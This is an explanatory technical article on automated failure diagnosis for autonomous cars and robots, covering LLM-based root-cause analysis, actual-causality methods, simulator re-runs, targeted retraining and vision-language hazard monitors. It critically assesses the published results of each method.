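3. Conventional software selects unusual signals and events from that period. A language model condenses them into a shared timeline and a summary of each subsystem's state.
4. Four AI analysts, each in a separate session, look for causes using different techniques. One builds a fault tree, which works down from the symptom to the combinations of basic events that could produce it. Another repeatedly asks why something happened, and compares where and when the problem occurred with where and when it could have occurred but didn't. The other two trace the relevant code and check recent changes to it.
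5. If the ticket contained a theory, only a fifth analyst receives it and tests it.
6. The system merges explanations that describe the same mechanism and ranks them. Explanations that several analysts reached independently rank higher.

Each explanation must be falsifiable and include predictions. The analysts must also list evidence against their own explanations or state that they found none. They check whether each explanation fits the physical scene, for example whether an obstacle was within range of the truck's sensors.

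Running the expensive search of the recording once, instead of once per analyst, cut the median cost per incident from about $21 in an earlier prototype to $8.69.

The team tested the system on 12 past incidents that engineers had already solved, using the code as it stood just before each fix. They compared it with a single AI agent that had the same language model, code and telemetry tools. The table shows in how many incidents each one found a location that the engineers' fix had changed:

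| Location | System, top three explanations | Single agent, top three | System, first explanation | Single agent, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Module | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| File | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Function | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

The single agent had a median cost of $0.94. Both costs are small compared with that of an engineer's time, but for the price of one run of the full system, a company could run the single agent nine times and pool its answers, which might close the gap. Seegers and colleagues also caution that a difference of two incidents may be ordinary variation between runs.

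### The right file with the wrong explanation

Two of the company's engineers, who could see the actual fixes, rated the system's top three explanations for each incident. They accepted an explanation if following it would have put the fix in the right place. One engineer accepted at least one explanation in 9 of the 12 incidents, and the other in only 4, all among those 9. A study with only one rater would not have shown how much the result depended on who did the rating.

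The study gives some evidence that the full system is better than the single agent at finding faulty code. It gives no evidence on whether the full system is better at explaining failures, because the engineers didn't rate the single agent's explanations.

In three incidents, the system identified a file or module that the fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations. In another incident, the fix changed 17 files and none of the locations the system gave matched it, yet both engineers accepted the system's first explanation.

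Naming the right file doesn't identify the fault, because a file can contain many possible faults. In one incident, a test tilted a truck's trailer on a ramp while the dump body was raised, and a check on the roll angle stopped the job. After a remote restart, the truck finished dumping at the same tilt. The restart had created a new copy of the check, which reported a safe angle until a timer ran out, and the truck finished before then.

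The full system and the single agent both found the faulty function, but the single agent's first explanation covered only the roll-angle limits, not the restart. An engineer who tightened those limits would have edited the right function, but the truck might still have dumped its load after a restart.

In another incident, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp and, in some repeated runs, drove onto it. Its speed had briefly exceeded the limit, which switched off a component that searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and this hid the edge. The person who filed the ticket blamed the speed control for lacking hysteresis, a gap between the thresholds for switching something on and off. The fix added hysteresis to the terrain search instead.

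All three of the single agent's explanations followed the reporter's theory. One analyst that never received the theory found the real mechanism. Agreement between analysts is useful evidence, but here the system ranked the correct explanation third because no other analyst had reached it.

The timeline was often useful even when the explanations were wrong. Both engineers judged that it narrowed the search at least to the right area in 8 of the 12 incidents, including two in which neither accepted an explanation. They may have been generous, since a timeline looks clearer to someone who already knows the answer.

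This system diagnoses one incident at a time, after a person has noticed it and written a ticket, so it doesn't discover failure modes. But a company that had already discovered nine modes could use a similar system to check ten failures from each, at a cost of roughly $780. If the diagnoses within a mode differed, the failures grouped under it would probably have several causes.

### Comparing predictions with what happened

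A recording of a crash also shows where the other vehicles actually went, so software can compare their paths with what the car predicted. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *ACAV*, describe a system that does this for Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. It first discards parts of the recording that are unrelated to the crash. At each risky moment that remains, it checks for these errors in order:

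1. The car wrongly treated the other vehicle as unimportant.
2. It predicted the wrong path for that vehicle.
3. It chose an unsafe manoeuvre, such as overtaking at a junction.
4. It planned an unsafe speed.
5. It failed to follow its own plan, for example because it skidded.

The order matters because an early error can cause later ones. If the car wrongly predicted that a van would turn off the road, its plan to drive straight on may have been sensible given that prediction.

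Sun and colleagues introduced eight faults into Apollo, one at a time, and recorded 1,206 simulated crashes. Their system identified the right kind of error in 1,064 of them (88%). It did better on faults in prediction (96%) than in planning (86%), where several related errors often occurred together. This is a good test because the team knew the true cause, but some of the faults were obvious. One made the car treat every other vehicle as unimportant, which is much easier to detect than a prediction that is occasionally a little late.

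The system found at least one cause in 103 of 110 crashes of the unmodified software. It listed loss of control in all 103, because every crash in the dataset happened in rain or snow. Without safe runs in the same weather, we can't tell how much loss of control contributed to the crashes.

The system also doesn't re-run a crash with the suspected cause changed. In one recording, the car correctly predicted another vehicle's path only when it was less than 14 metres away and travelling at 10.83 metres per second (39 km/h). If it had to stop within 14 metres, it needed a deceleration of at least

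$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d} = \frac{10.83^2}{2 \times 14} \approx 4.2 \text{ m/s}^2$$

Most cars can manage that on a dry road but perhaps not on snow, so the late prediction and the slippery road may both have been needed for the crash. To find out, somebody would have to re-run the crash once with an earlier prediction and once with a dry road.

### What counts as a cause

The obvious test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when a second event would have produced the same outcome. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so by this test her throw wasn't a cause.

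Actual causality, a theory of what caused a particular past event, avoids this mistake. Roughly, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it when we hold certain other facts fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was an actual cause. Removing Billy's throw makes no difference, so his throw was not an actual cause.

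The same problem can arise in a crash. Suppose a car's software misses a parked van, and the brakes have also failed. The car still crashes if we fix only the software or only the brakes. An engineer who fixed one fault at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributed to the crash.

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, applied the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles on a track. They removed obstacles in different combinations and re-ran each crash. Let $V$ be the set of all obstacles, and let $O(S) = 1$ if the original crash still happens when only the obstacles in $S$ remain. A sufficient explanation is a set $S$ for which

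$$O(S) = 1$$

and no smaller part of $S$ would do. In other words, these obstacles are enough to reproduce the crash on an otherwise empty track.

A sufficient explanation doesn't show how to prevent the crash, because another set of obstacles might also be enough. The team, based mainly at King's College London, addressed this in a follow-up. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, define a necessary explanation as a set $N$ for which

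$$O(V \setminus N) = 0$$

and, again, no smaller part of $N$ would do. Removing these obstacles from the original track prevents the crash. One of their examples shows how the two differ:

| Obstacles on the track | Does the original crash happen? |
|---|---|
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

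Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation for this crash, so engineers can get more examples of it by keeping those three and varying everything else. To prevent the crash, they need to change both obstacles 1 and 3, which are a necessary explanation.

### How many re-runs it takes

The number of combinations doubles with every obstacle, so trying them all soon becomes impractical. Elimelech and colleagues therefore re-run the crash with random sets of obstacles removed, estimate how much each obstacle matters, and try the most important ones first.

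They tested this on 32 crashes. With 15 obstacles on the track, an exhaustive search took a median of 1,152 re-runs to find the smallest explanation, which typically contained three obstacles. The guided search found equally small explanations in a median of 399 re-runs. A faster version took 109, but its explanations had a median of 9.5 obstacles, so an engineer would have much more to examine.

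According to The Brighter Side of News' *Why do self-driving cars crash?*, the team says the search takes "orders of magnitude" less computation. The published totals show that it used about a third of the computation for explanations of the same quality and a tenth for less precise ones. With only six obstacles, the guided search took more re-runs than an exhaustive search.

In the follow-up, Yaacov and colleagues used necessary explanations to look for the smallest change that would prevent a crash. They moved only the obstacles in the explanation and compared this approach with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past simulations. In the simpler of two simulators, random changes also prevented every crash within 400 re-runs, but they altered the scene more. On one narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, the average change was 0.42 with necessary explanations,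 0.67 with DeCaF and 1.03 with random changes. A smaller change is more informative because it leaves fewer other differences that could explain why the car no longer crashed.

Removing an obstacle is still a drastic change, since moving it slightly further away might have kept the car safe. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to account for how large a change is needed to avoid a failure.

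All this work identifies causes in the car's surroundings. A company can't remove obstacles from public roads, so its engineers still need to find out why the software handled them badly.

### Changing the software

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that changes the surroundings first and then the software. In one simulated accident, a car stopped suddenly in a roundabout with a red truck ahead. When the system removed the truck and replayed the scene, the car drove on, so the truck had triggered the stop.

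The system then put the truck back and changed the car's settings. The car was designed to brake if a neural network estimated more than a 0.1 probability that it should. The truck looked a little like a red traffic light, and the estimate stayed around 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed didn't.

A driving system can have too many settings to try them all. Apollo, for example, has 1,114. ROCAS therefore compares the messages between software modules in the accident with those in the accident-free replay. It looks for the module whose messages diverged first and changes only that module's settings. This cut the number of settings to search by about 86%. Without this step, ROCAS found no faulty setting within 12 hours.

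Feng and colleagues tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. Earlier research had confirmed which settings were faulty. ROCAS found a setting that prevented the accident for 10 of the types. The seven accidents of the other two types happened because the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid a collision from the side, so no setting could have helped.

A change that prevents a failure isn't necessarily a good repair. The system prevented another kind of sudden stop, in which the car reacted to the wrong traffic light, by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car might drive through a real red light if the network was only 80% sure of it.

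Feng and colleagues checked for new hazards by running 200 more simulations, in which the changed settings did better than the original ones. But these simulations varied the original accidents only slightly, so they may have included few situations in which braking was right. The team acknowledges that people still have to work out why a setting mattered, and that ROCAS doesn't provide the fix.

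### When a re-run counts as evidence

The simulator must first reproduce the original failure with the scene unchanged. If it does so only some of the time, one safe run after a change is weak evidence that the change worked. For example, if the vehicle crashes in 60% of runs of the unchanged scene, a change that has no effect would still be followed by a safe run 40% of the time, but by five safe runs in a row only about 1% of the time.

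The test also has to check whether the same kind of failure happens again. Elimelech and colleagues show a case where removing an obstacle prevents the original crash, but the car then hits something else. If the test recorded only "crash" or "no crash", engineers would wrongly conclude that the obstacle had made no difference. The team treats crashes into different obstacles as different failures, but other problems would need other definitions.

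The car must also get into the same situation as before. Any crash disappears if the car never leaves its parking space. Feng and colleagues therefore require its movements before the accident to stay nearly the same:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{d-\delta} \left\lVert x_t - x'_t \right\rVert < \epsilon$$

Here $x_t$ is the car's state at time $t$ in the original run, $x'_t$ is its state in the re-run, and $d$ is the time of the accident. The comparison stops a short time $\delta$ before the accident, because the car has to behave differently at some point to avoid it. The total difference must stay below a small limit, $\epsilon$.

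The simulator has to include the suspected cause and whatever connects it to the failure. Glare can't affect a simulated car that receives the exact position of every object instead of camera images. A brake delay may not matter in a simulator where every command takes effect at once. Other road users should also react to changes in the car's behavior, or a repair may seem to cause a collision that a real driver would have avoided.

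A control helps to show that the suspected cause matters and that the crash wouldn't disappear after just any change. Engineers can change something irrelevant by a similar amount and check that the failure still occurs. Raising the maximum speed was the control in the roundabout example.

Gupta and colleagues' driving modes can't be tested in this way because people drove the cars, so there is no driving software to re-run. Their office robot's collisions are much better candidates because they happened in a simulator. For the collisions with blank walls, for example, engineers could add a pattern to the wall and repeat each run from the same starting point. If the robot hit the wall just as often, the lack of visual features probably wasn't the cause.

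### Repairing the cause and watching for recurrence

The last test is to repair the suspected cause in the real fleet and see whether the failure returns. This doesn't depend on a simulator, but it takes time. If a fault causes two incidents a week on average, then even if the repair did nothing, a week without incidents would happen by chance about 14% of the time, and two in a row about 2% of the time.

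After a repair, engineers should count how many times the failure could have occurred, as well as how many weeks have passed without it. If a robotaxi company repaired its cars' behaviour around school buses in June, a summer without incidents would show very little, because few school buses run in summer. The company would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars had met.

Even a lasting improvement doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, since a longer following distance can make up for a brake delay. It helps to check for an effect that would be expected only if the suspected cause were the real one. If a brake delay is suspected, for example, fixing it should also reduce late stops for pedestrians, which following distance doesn't affect.

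A failure that returns after a repair is hard to interpret. Waymo's robotaxis continued to pass stopped school buses illegally after the company had changed the software and issued a recall. The problem therefore wasn't fully solved, but the violations don't show whether the diagnosis or the repair was at fault. There is no sign that an automatic method produced the diagnosis, so this case doesn't test automatic failure-mode discovery.

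Logs of violations that occur after a repair could help to explain why the repair didn't prevent them. Suppose engineers had blamed late detection of a bus's flashing lights and improved the detector. If the new logs still showed late detection, the repair was incomplete. If the car detected the lights in time and drove on anyway, the diagnosis may have been wrong, or there may have been a second fault.

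Engineers could then re-run the old violations with the new software. If the car now stopped, the original diagnosis was probably right for those cases, and the later violations had another cause. If it detected the lights earlier but still drove past them, late detection alone could not explain the old violations either.

Remote assistance may also cause a failure. A car might stop for a bus, ask a person at a remote centre whether the lights are flashing, and drive on after receiving a wrong answer, even though its detector could be working perfectly. Unless the log includes the question and the answer, engineers may try to repair the software again when they should change what the remote worker sees or how much the car relies on the answer.

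## Using failure modes for retraining and monitoring

A company can act on a failure mode without knowing its true cause. If engineers collect training data where a robot keeps crashing, the data may help reduce the crashes, whether the robot failed to see a wall or turned too late. A monitor on a vehicle can also warn of a collision by detecting signs that tend to come before one, even if they don't cause it.

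### Extra data where the office robot crashed

Gupta and colleagues retrained their office robot in simulation. They found the parts of the building that matched each failure mode and used a conventional planner to generate paths there that the robot could physically follow. They added the resulting samples, about 40,000, to the original training data, trained the existing policy for 20 more iterations, and ran it from 50 starting positions in the same building.

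The share of runs that failed dropped from 46% to 18%. In a comparison reported in the March 2026 version, adding the same number of samples collected uniformly reduced it only to 34%.

If each of the three figures comes from 50 runs, the robot failed 23 times before retraining, 17 times after training on the uniform data and 9 times after training on the targeted data. The drop from 23 to 9 is too large to be chance. The difference between 17 and 9 is less conclusive, because a difference at least that large would occur about 11% of the time if the two datasets were equally good. Gupta and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems fair.

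If the gap is real, the modes helped the team find useful data, but some of the causes the VLM named could still be wrong. For example, the VLM might attribute several collisions to a blank wall's lack of texture when the real fault was the robot's habit of turning too late. The planner's paths past that wall would still help, because they would show the robot how to steer there.

The comparison with uniform data also doesn't show whether the improvement came from the modes or just from knowing where the robot crashed. The team could have collected 40,000 samples around the recorded collisions without explaining or grouping any of them. If that had also cut failures to 18%, the modes would have added little to the retraining. They should be more useful in a new building, where engineers could collect data at glass doors and blank walls before the robot hit any, but a test in the same building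 can't measure that benefit.

### CorrectAD and generated driving data

Collecting data near collisions is dangerous with real cars, so *CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) generates video instead. It aims to fix planned collisions. A planner receives recorded camera images and outputs a path for the next few seconds, which nobody drives. The run counts as a failure if the path comes too close to a vehicle, a pedestrian or a barrier.

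The system then works as follows:

1. GPT-4o receives images from six cameras with the planned path drawn on them. Three separate prompts ask whether the foreground, the background or the weather caused the collision, and how confident the model is.
2. If its confidence in a category is high enough, the model names a specific cause, such as dim light that hides the road markings.
3. A language model turns this cause into a description of the training scenes needed.
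4. The system searches the existing training data for matching scenes and extracts the layout of their roads and vehicles.
5. A video generator called DriveSora makes new footage from each layout. The layout already contains the position of every vehicle, so nobody has to label the footage.
6. The team retrains the planner on the old and new data, and the process starts again.

The three categories came from human experts, who wrote explanations for 27 failures and voted on the best ones. The team then clustered keywords from these explanations into three groups. The categories are also very broad, since "foreground" could cover anything from a parked van to a child running into the road.

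Ma and colleagues tested the system on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with a planner called UniAD. They also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

| Extra training data | Average collision rate |
|---|---|
| None (the original planner) | 0.31% |
| Random copies of existing scenes | 0.35% |
| Generated video, not matched to failures | 0.31% |
| Scenes matched to failures, without generated video | 0.29% |
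| Generated video matched to failures | 0.19% |

Retraining on generated video lowered the original planner's collision rate only when the system matched the video to the planner's failures. This is decent evidence that targeting helps, though the number of failures is small. In a case study of the validation scenes, failures fell from 22 to 14 over three rounds. With another planner, VAD, the collision rate fell only from 0.22% to 0.20%.

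In Ma and colleagues' test on nuScenes, the planner had 16 failures after the second round, and 10 of these remained after the third, so the last round fixed 37.5% of them. The paper reports that the system corrects 62.5% of failures, but that figure seems to be the share that the last round did not fix. The planner also failed in four new cases, and the total number of failures fell by 36% over all three rounds.

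Retraining may help even when the named cause is wrong. In one example, explanations from a human expert, the full system and a simpler prompt all cited the slippery road in a rainy scene as at least part of the cause of a collision. But the collision was not physical; it was recorded because a planned path came too close to another object. That calculation doesn't include tyre grip, so a slippery road can't have caused the failure. Training on more rainy scenes might still have helped, because rain also affects what the cameras record.

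### RoboCoEvo and one repair per mode

*RoboCoEvo* (Qi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether grouping failures helps. It retrains policies for simulated household and tabletop robots, using an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The agent reviews a sample of failed runs and groups those that get stuck at the same stage in the same way. For example, a two-armed robot may arrive at a closed drawer with both hands full. For each group, or failure mode, the agent writes a detector, a short program that searches the recorded positions and states of the robot and the objects for its pattern. The system then applies the detectors to all the failed runs. Each detector marks when the pattern first appears and an earlier moment when the robot could still have avoided it.

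The agent then writes one recovery program for each mode. The system accepts a program only if it completes the failed stage in at least 70% of test cases that the agent did not use to develop it. To get more training data from each failure, the system makes slightly altered copies of it, for instance by moving an object. The policy learns from equal parts successful recoveries and original demonstrations. The next round starts with the new policy's failures.

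After two rounds, the policies did better on all three benchmarks without any help from the agent:

| Benchmark | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin (50 tabletop tasks) | 79% | 90% | 93% |
| RoboCasa (10 kitchen tasks) | 79% | 88% | 91% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K (6 long household tasks) | 23% | 29% | 34% |

To find out why, Qi and colleagues trained several versions of the policy for one task, in which a robot puts three soda cans into a trash can. Each version got about 9 to 10 hours of new data and 40 test runs:

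| New training data | Goal conditions met | Runs fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 43% |
| Successful runs, not aimed at failures | 64% | 35% |
| A separate recovery for each failure | 27% | 20% |
| One recovery program per mode | 76% | 50% |
| One program per mode, plus altered copies | 84% | 58% |

Surprisingly, in the third row, data aimed at the robot's failures made the policy much worse. A separate agent had solved each failure in its own way. Qi and colleagues think the policy couldn't learn from such inconsistent examples, since a robot with this many joints can reach the same object in many ways. Data from hard places therefore doesn't always help, although the office experiment might suggest it does. Grouping the failures helped because similar ones got the same correction, and it also reduced the text the agents had to process by a factor of 16.

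With shared programs, 20 of 40 runs succeeded, compared with 8 of 40 without them. The comparison covers one task, but the difference is large for that number of runs. This is the best evidence so far that grouping failures can help with repairing them as well as counting them.

The agent could do this without correctly identifying why the policy failed. In 69% of test runs on a RoboTwin task, the original policy failed because the robot hovered over a bell without pressing it. After the first round, this no longer caused any failures. The recovery program only had to show the robot how to finish the task from that position.

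This kind of training can't repair some faults, such as a delay in a car's brakes. Like Zetta and DISEIL, the detectors rely on exact positions from a simulator.

### New failures after each repair

Zetta's repairs exposed new failures, and retraining can do the same. The clearest example from Qi and colleagues is a task in which the robot must open a cabinet, take out a jar, open its lid, fetch a sausage and put it in the jar. They recorded how far the robot got:

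| Furthest point reached | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar still in the cabinet | 51% | 12% | 3% |
| Jar out, lid still closed | 24% | 40% | 18% |
| Lid open, sausage reached | 24% | 48% | 79% |

The robot never completed the task, even after two rounds of retraining, so the success rate alone would suggest that the retraining had failed. But after the first round, the robot was getting the jar out far more often and so had more chances to fail at the lid. An engineer who looked only at the lid failures would wrongly conclude that this round had made the robot worse at opening it.

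A set of failure modes can therefore become outdated as soon as engineers act on it. The first detectors matched at least 94% of the original policies' failed runs to the correct mode. When Qi and colleagues applied them to the retrained policies, that share fell to between 54% and 72%, depending on the benchmark. It rose back to at least 93% after the agent revised the detectors. A company's old ranking of modes may be a poor guide to the next repair until it repeats the discovery step.

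### A monitor that has a list of known modes

Failure modes can also help monitor a robot or car while it is moving. Gupta and colleagues give a model (o4-mini in the June 2025 version) a series of recent camera images and the list of discovered modes with their descriptions and keywords. They prompt the model to estimate where the vehicle is heading, look for hazards on that path and compare the scene with the list. The model then outputs the name of a known mode, a short description of a new one, or "SAFE".

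They ran the same monitor with and without the list. The June 2025 version gives these results:

| Test | List of modes | Failures detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar dashcam clips | No | 42.8% | 14.7% | 54.1 |
| Nexar dashcam clips | Yes | 71.4% | 27.5% | 71.4 |
| Another dashcam dataset | No | 64.0% | 20.0% | 69.6 |
| Another dashcam dataset | Yes | 83.0% | 30.0% | 77.9 |
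| Office, same building | No | 51.7% | 0.4% | 67.4 |
| Office, same building | Yes | 65.0% | 1.0% | 77.2 |
| Office, different building | No | 45.9% | 10.1% | 40.5 |
| Office, different building | Yes | 67.6% | 13.8% | 50.0 |

The list raised the F1 score in all four tests, but it also caused more false alarms. On the Nexar clips, the false-positive rate almost doubled.

Part of the improvement could come from flagging more clips. If the monitor without the list had flagged additional clips at random until its false-positive rate reached 27.5%, it would have detected about 51% of the failures. With the list it detected 71.4%, so its additional flags were much better than random. But a monitor without the list could probably also beat random flagging if its prompt told it to be more cautious. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-positive rate.

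Another useful baseline would be a list of common crash types that a language model wrote without access to any logs. If that list worked equally well, the improvement would not depend on the discovered modes.

The F1 score overstates how practical the driving monitor is, because about half the clips in the Nexar test were failures. A car that assessed one harmless clip a minute and wrongly flagged 27.5% of them would raise a false alarm about every four minutes. The rate might be lower in ordinary driving, which is less eventful than Nexar's harmless clips. Still, a car that braked hard at each false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

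The list itself may cause some of the false alarms, because it includes common conditions such as rain and darkness.

The monitor's main strength is that it works fairly well in unfamiliar surroundings. The best publicly available method from Nexar's competition, a trained video classifier, scored an F1 of 65.3 with 6.9% false alarms on Nexar clips, but its F1 fell to 25.2 on the other dashcam dataset. A small network trained on the office robot's collisions slightly outperformed the VLM monitor in the original building, but it wrongly flagged 93.7% of safe runs in the new one.

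An anomaly detector based on a language model did worst on the Nexar clips, catching only 7.1% of the failures. That makes sense, since a car braking ahead is not unusual.

### The three-frame rule

In the office, the monitor often mistook furniture in the background for a hazard. Gupta and colleagues therefore made it raise an alarm only if it detected danger in three consecutive images. This works well for brief mistakes. If the monitor wrongly flagged 20% of images and the mistakes were independent, it would wrongly flag three in a row 0.8% of the time. But a chair that looks dangerous in one image will often look dangerous in the next, so the rule helps less than this in practice.

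The rule also delays every alarm. The office images are half a second apart, so the third arrives one second after the first. At its top speed of 0.6 metres per second, the robot moves 60 centimetres in that time. Gupta and colleagues found that the rule also made the monitor miss some collisions, because a brief view of free space could interrupt a series of warnings.

False alarms remained a problem in the second building, where only about 40% of the alarms were right, compared with about 95% in the first. The 40% figure follows from an F1 score of 50 with 67.6% of failures detected.

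### Whether the warning comes in time

The driving monitor gave an average warning of 610 milliseconds, compared with 473 without the list. At 60 km/h, a car covers about 10 metres in 610 milliseconds. It needs about 20 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If the obstacle is stationary, the speed at impact is

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a\,v\,(T - r)}$$

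where $v$ is the car's initial speed, $a$ is the deceleration, $T$ is the warning time and $r$ is the time that passes before the brakes take effect:

| Response time | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| None | 42 km/h |
| 0.3 seconds | 52 km/h |
| 0.61 seconds or more | 60 km/h |

Even an instant response would only make the crash less severe. A large model that reasons before answering often takes more than a second, and by then the car has crashed. The driving monitor also gets only three images a second, so a hazard can be visible for up to a third of a second before the monitor receives an image of it. The three-frame rule would be useless here, because waiting for two more images would take 0.67 seconds, longer than the average warning.

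Some warnings may come much earlier than the average, and those could be useful. Faster models would also help, but even a perfect monitor would have only about the 1.6 seconds that Nexar's annotators allowed a driver on average.

The office robot has a better chance of responding in time because it is slow. In the second building, it had an average of 1.21 seconds' warning, during which it would travel about 73 centimetres at top speed. If the model took one second to respond, the robot would have about 13 centimetres left to stop. Gupta and colleagues show one run in which an alarm activated a backup controller and the robot avoided the collision. They don't report how many collisions the alarm and backup controller would prevent overall.

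For cars, a VLM monitor seems better suited to hazards that develop slowly. It could recognise low sun or a crowded street and have the car slow down well in advance, while a smaller, faster network handled emergencies.

### Failures that are not on the list

A monitor with a list of known failure modes may overlook new ones. If the list contains chairs, walls and bins, the monitor may miss a cable hanging from the ceiling. It might also wrongly assign the cable to a known mode, as can happen when a language model assigns explanations to modes.

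So far this risk rests on an argument rather than a measurement. Gupta and colleagues let the model describe a new type of failure, which should reduce the risk. The list also improved overall detection in a different building and on a different dashcam dataset. But most failures in those tests may have belonged to modes already on the list, and the overall detection rates don't show how well the monitor detected failures of other types.

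The closest evidence comes from RoboCoEvo, where outdated detectors missed many failures of the retrained policies. This is expected, because each detector is a program that searches for one specific pattern. A VLM can recognise hazards that nobody described to it, so its detection rate might fall much less when a policy is retrained.

Researchers could test this with the existing office data by removing one mode from the list, such as glass doors and mirrors, and running the monitor on the collisions in that mode. If the monitor detected fewer of them with the incomplete list than with no list, the list would be causing the monitor to miss new dangers. Repeating this for each mode would show how much a company risks by relying on a list that is never complete.
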